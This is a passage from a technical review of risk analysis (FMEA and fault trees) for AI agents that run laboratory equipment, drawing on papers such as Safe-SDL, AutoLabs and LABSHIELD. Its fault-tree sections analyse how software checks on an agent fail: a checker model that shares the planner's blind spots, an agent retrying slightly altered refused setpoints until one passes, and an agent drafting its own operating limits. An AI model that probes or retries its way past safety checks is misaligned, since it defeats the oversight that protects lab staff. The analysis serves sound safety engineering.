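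Action Priority has only three levels, while the RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, so a long inventory may have dozens of high-priority entries with no order among them. The handbook's scoring scales are written for vehicles and factories, so a laboratory would have to decide for itself what counts as a severity of 10. Action Priority also uses the same scores as the RPN, so it cannot help much if those scores are unreliable.

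### Do different teams produce the same FMEA?

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested this by asking two teams to separately analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin in one English hospital trust. Each team had seven members, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and held four 90-minute meetings. Both had the same start and end points for the process.

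| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps in the process | 8 | 10 |
| Failures identified | 50 | 50 |
| Range of RPNs | 12–168 | 32–576 |
| Total RPN of the shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| RPN for "drug out of stock" | 16 | 210 |

Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and the two teams gave none of them the same RPN. The differences in severity and detection scores were statistically significant, while the difference in probability scores narrowly missed significance. The teams also disagreed on what to fix first, as their top-five lists had no failure in common. Among the shared failures, both teams gave fairly high scores to doses given at the wrong time or rate.

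The small overlap suggests that both teams missed many failures. If each had picked 50 failures at random from the same pool, an overlap of 17 would imply a pool of about 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or 147 failures. Together the teams found about 83. This estimate is rough, because teams don't pick at random and Shebl sometimes had to match one broad failure with several narrow ones.

The teams' expertise probably explains part of the difference. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its process. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The study shows that two competent teams can produce very different lists, but with only two teams and one process, it can't show how much teams would normally differ.

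Shebl and colleagues later compared the lists with the trust's own incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams' probability scores also had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything, and 22 is a small number. Still, a team that had read the reports first would almost certainly have listed omitted doses.

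The process maps did better, matching what a researcher saw on the wards. Shebl and colleagues conclude that FMEA is useful for understanding a process but that hospitals should not rely on it alone to set priorities.

Bright and colleagues found more agreement, though on an easier task. Six people at the cancer centre identified 57 failure modes and scored them after several training sessions. Five others scored the same list after a single 30-minute meeting. The two groups' average RPNs differed significantly for only 5% of the items, and Bright and colleagues took this as a sign that short training is enough.

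This result calls for caution because the second group did not have to find any failures, which is where Shebl's teams differed most, and because with so few people scoring, even fairly large differences can fail to reach statistical significance. The mean RPN was 68 in the first group and 95 in the second. The second group's median was 96, so more than half of its scores would have exceeded the cutoff of 92. The average scores of physicists and radiation therapists also differed significantly for 12% of the items.

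Many teams do not formally record how much their members disagree on scores. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026), staff at a Finnish children's hospital settled every score by group discussion and did not score individually. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures separately, but the team did not formally record their differences before agreeing on final scores. Keeping the individual scores would take almost no extra work, and a wide spread would show which entries need better evidence.

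Another remedy is to replace judgement with measurement. In *Risk analysis and assessment based on Sigma metrics and intended use*, Xia, Xue and colleagues (2018) rated 42 blood tests at a hospital laboratory in Shenzhen, partly by their measured accuracy and consistency. A test scored well if its errors stayed far inside the allowed limit. They still used a questionnaire to rate the severity of a wrong result and still multiplied the scores, so this solved only part of the problem. A laboratory with an agent could similarly base the occurrence score on the model's measured error rates.

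Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, quotes an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical healthcare FMEA, based on eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. The Finnish teams spent far less time, usually two meetings per process, but found only about seven failures per process. Even with these shorter analyses, the hospital dropped seven of the 19 proposed because staff were too busy. A laboratory that changes its model every few months is unlikely to repeat a 96-hour analysis each time, so it needs to know which rows a new model affects.

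### Extending FMEA to model development

The three agent rows above begin with a bad command or a bad skill, but some of the causes lie in how developers trained the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts a form of FMEA that manufacturers use to find weak points in a production process and applies it to the development of a machine-learning model. Several of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles.

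They divide development into eleven steps, from requests for data through training and deployment to feedback from use. A template lists failure modes for each step, with possible causes and good practice to prevent them. In the data preparation step, for example, poor handling of missing values can bias the model, and the listed good practice is a standard cleaning procedure. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team find further causes. The team then ranks the entries by RPN, which has all the problems described above.

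The template could save a development team from starting from scratch, but some of its advice doesn't closely match the problems it is meant to address. For example, Schmitt and colleagues suggest checking data quality as a remedy for delays in bringing in data, but this would not shorten the delays. They also acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated the method's benefits on a real example.

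A laboratory that rents a language model can't fill in most of the template, because it has no access to the training data and no control over the training. It can use the last three steps, which cover deployment, validation and feedback. These include useful safeguards, such as returning to an earlier version and monitoring for drift. But they address the general quality of the model's outputs and have no entries for an instrument driver that misreads a unit, a reactor that somebody moved or a prompt that a chemist edited.

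The gap is clearest for saved skills. Schmitt and colleagues warn that a model may learn something wrong while in use, and they advise developers not to let models learn during use. But an agent can save a skill without changing the model's weights, so a laboratory could follow this advice and still lose product to the shortened settling time.

One chapter of the car industry's handbook fits an operating agent more closely. AIAG (2019) announced it as a supplementary FMEA for "Monitoring and System Response", and the version in SAE International's standard includes scores for how often a fault arises and how well the system monitors for it. For the deck row, the monitoring score would depend on whether the harness can detect the forgotten reactor before the arm moves. A camera scan that runs only after a logged intervention would score poorly if technicians often forget to log interventions.

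## A fault tree for an overheated reaction

A reactor with several safeguards usually overheats only when more than one of them fails, so a fault tree suits it better than an FMEA. Adding probabilities to the tree also shows roughly how likely each combination of failures is. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, February 2026), which proposes a safety architecture for self-driving laboratories, describes a suitable system to analyse.

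The paper starts from what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", which means that a command can be valid code and still be dangerous, like the mistaken 160 °C setpoint in the hot-plate example. Errors can also spread through the laboratory. In a "cognitive-to-kinetic" cascade, the model makes a mistake and the equipment turns it into heat or movement. In a "sensing-to-cognition" cascade, a sensor misreports conditions in the laboratory and the system bases later decisions on the false information.

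Zhang and colleagues describe a sensing failure in automated chemistry. A synthesis produced both its target and a byproduct with the same mass-to-charge ratio, and mass spectrometry did not at first distinguish them. The system continued with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The loss was mainly scientific, but a false temperature reading could affect later steps in the same way, with worse results.

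### The proposed safeguards

Safe-SDL begins with operating limits, which engineers write as inequalities. A chemistry laboratory might require the reactor's temperature to stay below the maximum its materials can tolerate and its pressure below 80% of the vessel's rated burst pressure. The system may operate only while every limit holds.

Each physical operation then follows a protocol called CRUTD, which borrows the idea of a transaction from databases:

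1. Create: the agent requests a change, and the system logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. Read: the system reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. Undergo: a digital twin, which is a simulation of the laboratory, runs the operation from start to finish.
4. Test: the system compares the simulated results with the limits.
5. Do: the hardware carries out the operation, and the system aborts it if the readings depart too far from the prediction.

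A final step confirms that the result matches the request. If something fails along the way, the system aborts the operation and rolls it back where appropriate. But nobody can take a catalyst back out of a reactor, so most of the protection has to come from the steps before "Do".

During execution, a filter between the agent and the heater limits each command. It uses a control barrier function, a mathematical measure of how far the system is from danger. For temperature, the condition is

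dT/dt ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

where T is the reactor's temperature, T_max is the limit and γ is a constant that engineers choose. In words, the reactor may warm only at a rate proportional to its remaining distance from the limit. With a limit of 80 °C and γ at 0.1 per minute, it may warm by 5 °C a minute at 30 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 70 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the agent asks for more, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition. It passes safe commands unchanged.

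The condition lets the temperature rise gradually all the way to the limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as driving the temperature away from the limit. T_max should therefore be well below the temperature at which anything dangerous happens.

The guarantee also assumes that the equipment can cool the vessel fast enough to meet the filter's condition. If a reaction gives off enough heat to warm the vessel by 8 °C a minute and full cooling can lower its temperature by only 5 °C a minute, the vessel warms by 3 °C a minute whatever the filter does. The condition allows that rate only up to 50 °C, so above that temperature no available command satisfies it. The filter therefore needs a good model of how much heat the reaction gives off, which is hardest to get for a new reaction.

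The mathematics also assumes continuous measurement and control. If the system set the warming rate when the vessel was at 30 °C and did not check again for 15 minutes, the vessel could reach 105 °C. Finally, the filter needs an accurate temperature reading. If the probe read 30 °C too low, a vessel at 80 °C would register as 50 °C, and the filter would allow it to keep warming by 3 °C a minute.

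### What Zhang and colleagues tested

The paper's main example of a prevented accident is a reaction in which the agent tries to add all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the protocol rejects the command, and the agent submits a new plan to add it drop by drop over 30 minutes. Zhang and colleagues call this a "documented intervention" but don't identify the reaction, laboratory or date, and include no temperature log. A note at the end of the paper leaves empirical deployment results to future versions. The case is best read as an illustration of how the safeguards should work together.

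They connect the example to UniLabOS, an operating system for automated laboratories. *UniLabOS* (Gao et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the system, describes no control barrier function and no prevented runaway. The UniLabOS protocol is also called CRUTD, but its letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete, and it is meant to keep the digital record of materials in step with their physical movement. A successful test of one CRUTD therefore doesn't show that the other works.

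Gao and colleagues tested some protections. They disconnected the computer that ran a battery-assembly station, and the scheduler paused that station's tasks while a separate station kept mixing electrolytes. In a water-electrolysis experiment, dissolved solids surged to 1,965 parts per million, and the controller switched to a gentler mode that cut the current from 1.5 A to about 0.69 A. These tests covered a lost connection and an automatic response to a sensor, but they do not show how often the system stops an unsafe command from an agent.

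Most of the other evidence in *Safe-SDL* comes from other groups' work, including published results from LabSafety Bench, a test of how well language models recognise laboratory hazards. Poor results on such a test are a good reason to put safeguards around a model, but they can't show that these particular safeguards work. Zhang and colleagues define useful measures for that, such as the share of safe operations the system wrongly blocks and the delay between detecting a hazard and acting on it, but they report no values for either.

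### Building the tree

H. Watson and A. Mearns developed fault trees at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the US Air Force, according to *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni, 2024). The method suits a central claim of Safe-SDL, that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting through several independent layers of protection.

The unwanted event in this tree is "vessel overheats and is not shut off". The controller relies on a thermocouple, a type of temperature probe, and the reactor also has a hardware cutout with its own sensor. The tree and its probabilities are invented for illustration, and the letters have different meanings from those in the hot-plate tree.

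```
Vessel overheats and is not shut off
└── AND
    ├── OR: vessel overheats
    │   ├── AND: unsafe setpoint reaches the heater
    │   │   ├── A: agent requests an unsafe setpoint     0.01
    │   │   └── B: software check passes it              0.05
    │   └── C: thermocouple reads low                    0.001
    └── D: cutout fails                                  0.01
```

All the probabilities are per run. B occurs if Safe-SDL's limits, simulation and filter all let the unsafe setpoint through. Its probability is the share of unsafe setpoints that get through, which a laboratory can't work out from the share of all requests that these checks approve. C bypasses the software because the controller and the filter both rely on the false reading.

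In symbols, the unwanted event is ((A and B) or C) and D. If the four events are independent, the calculation goes as follows:

- A and B: 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005
- (A and B) or C: 0.0005 + 0.001 − 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0014995
- with D: 0.0014995 × 0.01 = 0.000014995

This is about 1.5 in 100,000. A laboratory with ten runs a day could expect the event about once in 18 years.

Multiplying out the brackets gives (A and B and D) or (C and D), so the minimal cut sets are {A, B, D} and {C, D}. Each contains at least two events, which agrees with the claim about single failures.

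The set {C, D} contributes about two-thirds of the risk, although the agent requests an unsafe setpoint ten times as often as the thermocouple reads low. A perfect software check would reduce the total only from 1.5 to 1 in 100,000. The cutout appears in both sets, so halving its failure probability would halve the total.

That probability depends partly on maintenance. A broken cutout can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or the vessel overheats. If it breaks at a steady rate of once in 50 years and staff test it once a year, it will be broken about 1% of the time, which is the value of D in the tree. Monthly tests would reduce D, and the whole risk, by a factor of 12.

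The tree is also useful because the unwanted event is too rare to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that its probability is below 1.5 in 100,000, a laboratory would need about 200,000 runs without an accident. It would need only about 3,000 checks without a low reading to show that C is below 0.001.

### A checker that shares the planner's mistakes

Many laboratories would be tempted to use a second language model as the software check. If it has the same blind spots as the model that plans the experiment, and B rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the chance of A and B together rises to 0.005. The unwanted event then becomes four times as likely, at about 6 in 100,000.

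There is some evidence for a value as high as 0.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each model is wrong in 8% of cases, this correlation implies that when one is wrong, another is also wrong about 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 = 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

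Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. In the same experiments, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as several models from one company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

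A different type of model may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with two "decision models", another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

None of these experiments tested laboratory commands, so they can't supply a value for B. Mistakes in the reference answers could also inflate the correlation, because several correct models would then appear to make the same error. This matters more for models that are rarely wrong, since a few bad reference answers could account for many of their apparent errors.

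*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) covers a task closer to a software check. Language models looked for errors in action plans that other models had written. One checker found 62–68% of the errors and the best pairing of checker and planner found 90%, so the checkers missed between 10% and 38%. If B's probability were in that range, the unwanted event would have a probability of 2 to 4.8 in 100,000. These were errors in plans rather than unsafe setpoints, but the result suggests that 0.05 is optimistic for a check of this kind.

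Fixed rules avoid some of the problem. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, with 61 tools, 13 of them for motor control. Every call passes through a deterministic software layer before a tool runs. The developers tested this layer with four language models to see whether it worked regardless of which model ran the agent. A rule that rejects every setpoint above 70 °C doesn't share a model's blind spots, although the limit itself can still be wrong.

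The planner and the rule can also rely on the same wrong information. If the inventory they both use lists a bottle of ethanol as water, the planner may request 90 °C and the rule may allow it.

A related weakness can arise when an agent helps write its own limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chose samples and submitted them to a real instrument for chemical analysis. The agent drafted the limits for each campaign, including the method, the number of injections and the permitted samples. An expert had to approve the draft, but if the expert missed a mistake, the agent could act on it and the software would accept the result. During the trial, someone raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 at the researcher's request by writing directly to the campaign record, because the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign.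 No harm resulted, but the fault tree for that laboratory would need a separate event for a changed limit.

Liu and colleagues report that their software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls (2.6%). This rate is a poor estimate of A because the software did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous. Its reasons for refusing or deferring calls included a full queue and a sample already waiting for analysis.

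Even if the check caught nothing (B = 1), the risk in this tree would rise to no more than about 7.3 times the original, because the cutout would still work 99% of the time.

### A cutout that shares the thermocouple

Now give the software check its original value and connect the cutout to the controller's thermocouple. This creates a common-cause failure like the one with the shared probe on the hot plate, and the unwanted event becomes

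((A and B) or C) and (C or D)

This simplifies to C or (A and B and D). The minimal cut sets are therefore {C} and {A, B, D}, so a low reading alone is enough to cause the event.

The probability rises to 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000005, or about 1 in 1,000, which is about 67 times the original risk. At ten runs a day, the laboratory could expect the event about every 100 days instead of every 18 years.

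| Design | Minimal cut sets | Probability per 100,000 runs | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {A, B, D}, {C, D} | 1.5 | 1 |
| Checker shares the planner's mistakes | {A, B, D}, {C, D} | 6.0 | 4 |
| Cutout shares the thermocouple | {A, B, D}, {C} | 100 | 67 |
| Both | {A, B, D}, {C} | 105 | 70 |

The bad checker leaves the cut sets unchanged, so listing them would not reveal the problem. The shared thermocouple does change them, but only if the analyst knows about the wiring and enters C in both places. An analyst who kept the original tree would calculate 1.5 in 100,000 and might spend the safety budget on a better model. With the shared thermocouple, even a perfect software check would reduce the risk by only 0.5%.

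Giving the cutout its own thermocouple removes most of the problem, but a technician might calibrate both probes against the same faulty reference. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect both parts at once. If one low reading in ten affects both thermocouples, the probability is about 11 in 100,000, nearly eight times the original figure.

The snapshot, simulation, filter and final confirmation in Safe-SDL's protocol all use sensor data, so one false temperature reading could mislead all of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring different kinds of sensors to agree before critical operations, and they treat a persistent gap between the simulation and the readings as a sign of a failing sensor or a bad model. For high-pressure work, they include relief devices that operate without the control system. Their claim of independent layers is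 more plausible for a laboratory that adopts these measures, but the layered structure alone does not make the sensors independent.

### Order, retries and changing prompts

Even if its gates are connected correctly, the tree ignores the order of events because an ordinary (static) fault tree has no internal state, as *One Net Fits All* (2018) explains. Suppose the software approves a setpoint and a technician then replaces the solvent with one that boils at a lower temperature. The approval is now out of date. If the technician instead changes the solvent and updates the record before the check, the software can reject the setpoint. An AND gate counts both cases as failures, so it doubles the estimated risk if the two are equally common.

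Dynamic fault trees can separate the two cases. They add gates such as the priority-AND gate, which fails only if its inputs fail in order from left to right. Dugan and colleagues invented dynamic trees in the early 1990s to overcome limitations of static trees, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013).

The spare gate, another addition, represents backup equipment. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (2018) distinguishes spares by how they fail while idle. A cold spare, such as a backup cooling pump that cannot fail until it starts, is safer than a hot spare, which is as likely to fail idle as running. A warm spare has different failure probabilities when idle and when running. The main pump and the backup can still fail together if they share a power supply. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) argues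 that static trees cannot represent such backups faithfully.

The analyst can model the shared thermocouple in a static tree by entering C twice, as in the calculation above. *Dynamic Fault Trees Analysis* (2017) describes a functional dependency gate for dynamic trees, in which one event triggers others, but using it here would give the same result.

Retries are harder to handle because the tree assumes one request per run, but an agent that is refused may change the setpoint slightly and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. This makes the unwanted event more than three times as likely. The problem mainly affects checks with variable answers and agents that vary their requests, since a fixed rule would refuse the same request every time.

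Fault trees have no loops, so an analyst has to add a separate branch for each attempt. This is manageable if the laboratory limits the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues' software refused three repeated identical calls, which they describe as preventing "a runaway resubmission loop". *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes another laboratory agent with a stricter rule for faults during a run, under which the same fault twice in a row requires human intervention. That agent's software identifies a fault by its type and the device or parameter involved. It ignores the wording of the error message, where volumes and times differ on every attempt. A limit of two attempts for refused setpoints would reduce the 40% to just under 10%.

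Safe-SDL requires an acknowledgement and a root-cause analysis after an aborted operation, so that the system doesn't simply try again. Zhang and colleagues don't specify who must provide them. In the catalyst example, the system rejects the first command and immediately prompts the agent to replan, and no person appears in the sequence. A laboratory adopting the design would have to decide whether the agent may acknowledge its own failure.

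Dynamic fault trees help least when probabilities change. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), which presents software for static and dynamic trees, restricts the basic events in dynamic trees to exponential distributions, so each part has a constant failure rate. That assumption may be reasonable for a relay, but a prompt edit can change an agent's error rate at once. Instrument drift and ageing reagents can also break the assumption. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) identifies both as changes that quickly degrade methods built for stable conditions.

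The type of request also matters, even when nobody edits anything. Suppose that 90% of requests are routine, with A at 0.001 and B at 0.01, while 10% are unusual, with A at 0.091 and B at 0.41. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.05, the same as in the original tree. But most unsafe setpoints come from unusual requests, which the checker also handles badly. The chance of A and B together is therefore about 0.0037 instead of 0.0005, and the unwanted event is about three times as likely. Separate trees for routine and unusual requests would show this increase, which is hidden in a single tree with average values.

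*A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019) extends fault trees to cover repairable parts and more realistic failure rates that vary with time. The laboratory still has to supply the numbers, and a new prompt has no operating history. After editing a prompt, staff could run about 300 test requests. If none produced an unsafe setpoint, they could be 95% confident that A was below 0.01, provided the tests resembled real work. To estimate B, they would need to send unsafe setpoints directly to the checker, and about 60 refusals in a row would support a value below 0.05.

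## Errors that begin in the model

In the overheating tree, a single event, A, covers every way the agent could request an unsafe setpoint. That is enough for a calculation, but an inventory should list the separate mistakes behind A because they call for different safeguards, such as a check on the model's arithmetic for misread recipes and a lock on the instrument for runs started without permission.

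### From a request to a robot's instructions

AutoLabs is a system of AI agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State. It turns a chemist's description of an experiment into a file for Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses chemicals into racks of vials. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLabs*, describe a supervisor agent that talks to the chemist and passes the work to five others:

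1. Understand and Refine restates the experiment and asks about anything ambiguous.
2. Chemical Calculations works out the amounts with four small Python functions, which take molecular weights from a database.
3. Vial Arrangement decides which chemicals go into which vials.
4. Processing Steps adds heating, stirring and waiting.
5. Final Steps puts everything in order, in a fixed format.

A Self-Checks agent then reviews the procedure, and the chemist chooses hardware options such as pipette tip size. Rule-based code translates the result into the robot's file, and a person has to verify the steps before the robot runs them.

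Using fixed code for the translation makes sense because a model could easily make a mistake in such a long file. But the code will translate a wrong amount as accurately as a right one. The pipeline also gets some chemical properties, including density, from a model. If the model gives double the true density, a volume calculated from a mass will be half the correct value.

At Ginkgo, a validation schema enforced the rules for permissible designs. AutoLabs instead gives the models written instructions describing the robot's limits. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions cannot guarantee compliance. They found that the models could lose track of them in long conversations, which is partly why they added the self-checks. The models also sometimes write the final steps too early, which makes AutoLabs stop planning immediately. A procedure could therefore reach the self-checks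 before all five agents have worked on it.

### Five experiments and 20 configurations

The team tested AutoLabs on five experiments and wrote a correct procedure for each one.

| Experiment | Steps in the correct procedure |
|---|---|
| Calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol | 6 |
| Electrolyte solutions with three lithium salts | 11 |
| Imine synthesis at three ammonia concentrations | 17 |
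| Ester synthesis, with samples diluted onto a second plate | 21 |
| Ester synthesis with six reaction times | 15 |

The agents ran on two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. A single agent used one or the other. A team of agents used either model throughout or a mix, with o3-mini for Understand and Refine and GPT-4o for the rest. These two single-agent versions and three team versions each had four forms: no tools, calculation tools alone, tools with guided self-checks, and tools with unguided self-checks. The researchers ran each of the 20 resulting configurations ten times.

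One score measured whether the procedure contained the right steps. Precision is the share of the generated steps that belong in the procedure, and recall is the share of the correct steps that the agents included. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A procedure with 19 correct steps, two missing and two that don't belong would have an F1 of about 0.90.

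The other score, nRMSE, measured errors in the amount of each chemical in each vial. It is the square root of the average squared error, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest correct amounts. Suppose a plate has 100 combinations of vial and chemical, and the correct amounts range from 0 to 500 µL. An error of 15 µL in every combination gives an nRMSE of 0.03. So does a single error of 150 µL with the other 99 amounts correct, although a laboratory might care much more about the single large error.

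Reasoning made the largest difference to the amounts. Teams that used o3-mini throughout had an average nRMSE of 0.03, 83% lower than the average for a single GPT-4o agent. The mixed teams reached 0.09 but did better on steps, with an average F1 of 0.86 compared with 0.80 for the full o3-mini teams, which tended to spread one addition of water over several steps.

No person took part in these tests. When an agent asked a question, software replied, "Please use your best judgment and proceed." Some of the errors were therefore guesses that a chemist's answer could have prevented. The team ran separate trials with people in the conversation. OpenAI had released both models more than a year before the paper appeared, so the error rates may not apply to current models. The same kinds of error may persist, since GPT-5, a newer model, still made a unit error at Ginkgo.

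### What the agents got wrong

Panapitiya and colleagues found four recurring errors: unnecessary additions of solvent, wrong volumes for diluted solutions, missing processing steps, and inconsistent units.

In the electrolyte experiment, models without reasoning treated a diluted stock solution as the pure chemical. The request called for ethylene carbonate at concentrations up to 1%, which the robot would dispense from a 1% stock solution. A 500 µL vial at 0.2% needs 1 µL of ethylene carbonate, which means adding 100 µL of stock. Adding only 1 µL of stock would make the solution 100 times too weak. Nothing would spill or overheat, and the chemist might conclude that ethylene carbonate has no effect. Switching to reasoning models reduced the nRMSE in this experiment by 82% for single agents and 89% for teams.

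Calculation tools did not remove the problem. In the three synthesis experiments, the mixed teams sometimes passed the wrong values to the tools, used units that didn't match the correct procedure, or left calculations unfinished. A tool that multiplies correctly still returns a wrong volume if the model enters the wrong mass, and the result may look more trustworthy because it came from a tool.

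In one attempt at the imine synthesis, the agents left out the stirring and the final step that returns the plate from 60 °C to room temperature. The F1 score counts every missing step equally, but an FMEA would list these two omissions in separate rows. Poor stirring might reduce the yield, while a plate left at 60 °C could keep reacting or burn someone who picks it up.

Panapitiya and colleagues attribute many of the missing settings to gaps in the prompt, such as missing ranges for shaker speed and temperature. For those entries, the cause column should list the prompt. The remedy is to complete the prompt, because even a better model would have to guess the missing ranges, though it might guess correctly more often.

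### Guided and unguided self-checks

AutoLabs reviews a procedure in two ways. Guided self-checks use a series of narrow questions about known errors, such as whether the procedure uses the right array of vials or combines several additions in one step. In unguided self-checks, the agent reviews the whole procedure for any mistake and revises it up to five times, stopping earlier if it finds no more errors.

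The o3-mini team with tools and guided checks had the lowest nRMSE, about 0.03, and the single o3-mini agent with the same additions had the highest F1, about 0.87. But guided checks may also have introduced errors. Among the mixed teams, only the one with guided checks added more than a little unnecessary water. The rule that each addition needs its own step may have led the model to split the water into several additions. The full o3-mini teams also split the water, even though their instructions and the self-checks both prohibited it.

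Unguided checks can in principle find an error that nobody has listed. But the reviewing agent receives the same system prompt and conversation as the agents that wrote the procedure, so if the shaker's range is missing from the prompt, the reviewer doesn't have it either. Planner and checker can then miss the same error, as in the fault tree. Each round of revision can also spoil a correct step.

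The comparison of self-checks uses average scores, which show only the net effect. A check that corrects ten volumes and introduces errors in two would score much like one that corrects eight and introduces none. A laboratory could tell them apart by saving each procedure before and after the check, and could then list "self-check makes a correct step wrong" as a failure mode with its own rate.

The claims for AutoLabs have become more modest. The preprint of *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) claimed "near-expert procedural accuracy" on difficult syntheses, while the journal version says that the system approaches expert-written procedures on the benchmark. In PNNL's announcement (2026), Panapitiya still describes such agents as "reliable, self-correcting partners". Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, emphasises that the system needs an expert in the loop, and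 the remaining errors support this.

### Running an instrument and interpreting its data

The AutoLabs scores apply to written procedures. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the next stages, operating an instrument and interpreting the results. They rebuilt 37 real physics measurements as virtual instruments, which calculate their readings from recorded data. In one task, the agent had to scan the surface of a crystal with a virtual atomic force microscope, count its terraces and measure the height of the steps between them.

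Ten configurations of commercial coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. Language models graded the runs against a rubric for each task. The configurations met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement, such as finding the instrument and setting up a scan, but only 28–46% of those for analysis, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right number.

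Cai and colleagues also sorted the missing rubric elements by type of failure. About 36% came from errors in quantitative analysis and only about 1.5% from errors in operating the instrument.

Some of the analysis errors may have begun during the measurement. When the agents received clean data files and had no instrument to run, the share of analysis criteria they met rose by 26 percentage points on average, and from 46% to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. The long measurement session may have distracted the models, or they may have collected poor data. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it removed the session and replaced the data at the same time.

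An error can appear in a later step than the one that caused it, which matters for the cause column of an inventory. If an agent takes too few readings around a peak and then reports the wrong peak height, "analysis error" describes what the reader of the report sees. The cause is a badly planned scan, which a better analysis script would not fix.

### Why 1.5% is not an occurrence score

An occurrence score should reflect how often a failure happens in a run or a command. The 1.5% figure is a share of the missing rubric elements, and its size depends on how many elements the graders assigned to each kind of work. It therefore doesn't justify giving "agent operates the instrument incorrectly" a very low occurrence score.

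In this benchmark, 76% of the elements concerned analysis and 24% measurement. An agent in the middle of both ranges misses 23.5% of the measurement elements and 63% of the analysis elements, so measurement accounts for about 11% of everything it misses. If the rubric had been half measurement and half analysis, measurement's share of its misses would have been 27% with the same miss rates. The classification is also rough. Software sorted the failures by keyword, and Cai and colleagues treat the counts only as a "coarse diagnostic".

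Virtual instruments can also hide mistakes that would cause errors on real ones. One example in the paper sweeps a magnet from −9 to 9 tesla in 200 steps, pausing for 0.01 seconds at each step, or two seconds in total. A real superconducting magnet of this strength usually takes many minutes to cover that range, and unless its driver waits for the field to settle, the agent will record readings against the wrong field. The virtual instruments also leave out much of the drift and hysteresis (dependence on previous settings) of real equipment, and they can't be used to test how an agent handles air bubbles in a tube or a state that the instrument doesn't report.

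The choice of tasks changes the results too. On a scale from 0 to 4, nine of the configurations averaged 1.88 on 37 tasks that experts prepared and 3.07 on 47 tasks that software generated from published papers. An occurrence score based on the easier set would make the same agents look much safer.

The benchmark also differs from a working laboratory in other ways. Cai and colleagues left out high-risk operations such as heating and cooling a cryostat, the vessel that keeps a sample extremely cold. The harness approved every request automatically, while the version for real laboratories can prompt a person for approval before it runs the agent's code. That version also saves new tools between sessions. The benchmark deleted them after each task, so it couldn't measure how often a faulty saved tool would spoil later experiments.

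The benchmark is more useful for finding failure modes than for scoring them. A laboratory could take the failure modes "wrong formula" and "too few readings" from it, run its own agent on its own instrument with harmless samples, and count these errors in each run.

### Recognising hazards

An agent can operate an instrument correctly and still fail to notice that it should stop. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise hazards in pictures of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink area, taken by cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. The team built 164 tasks around these scenes, using criteria from the OSHA rule that requires a chemical hygiene plan.

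Each task has one of four safety levels. The robot may carry out a harmless task, but it must verify or correct its actions during a low-risk one. It must stop and alert somebody if the risk is moderate, and refuse the task if the risk is high.

The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. They also took a semi-open test, in which they had to identify the unsafe factors in a scene, explain the hazard and plan a safe response. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

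| | Humans | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
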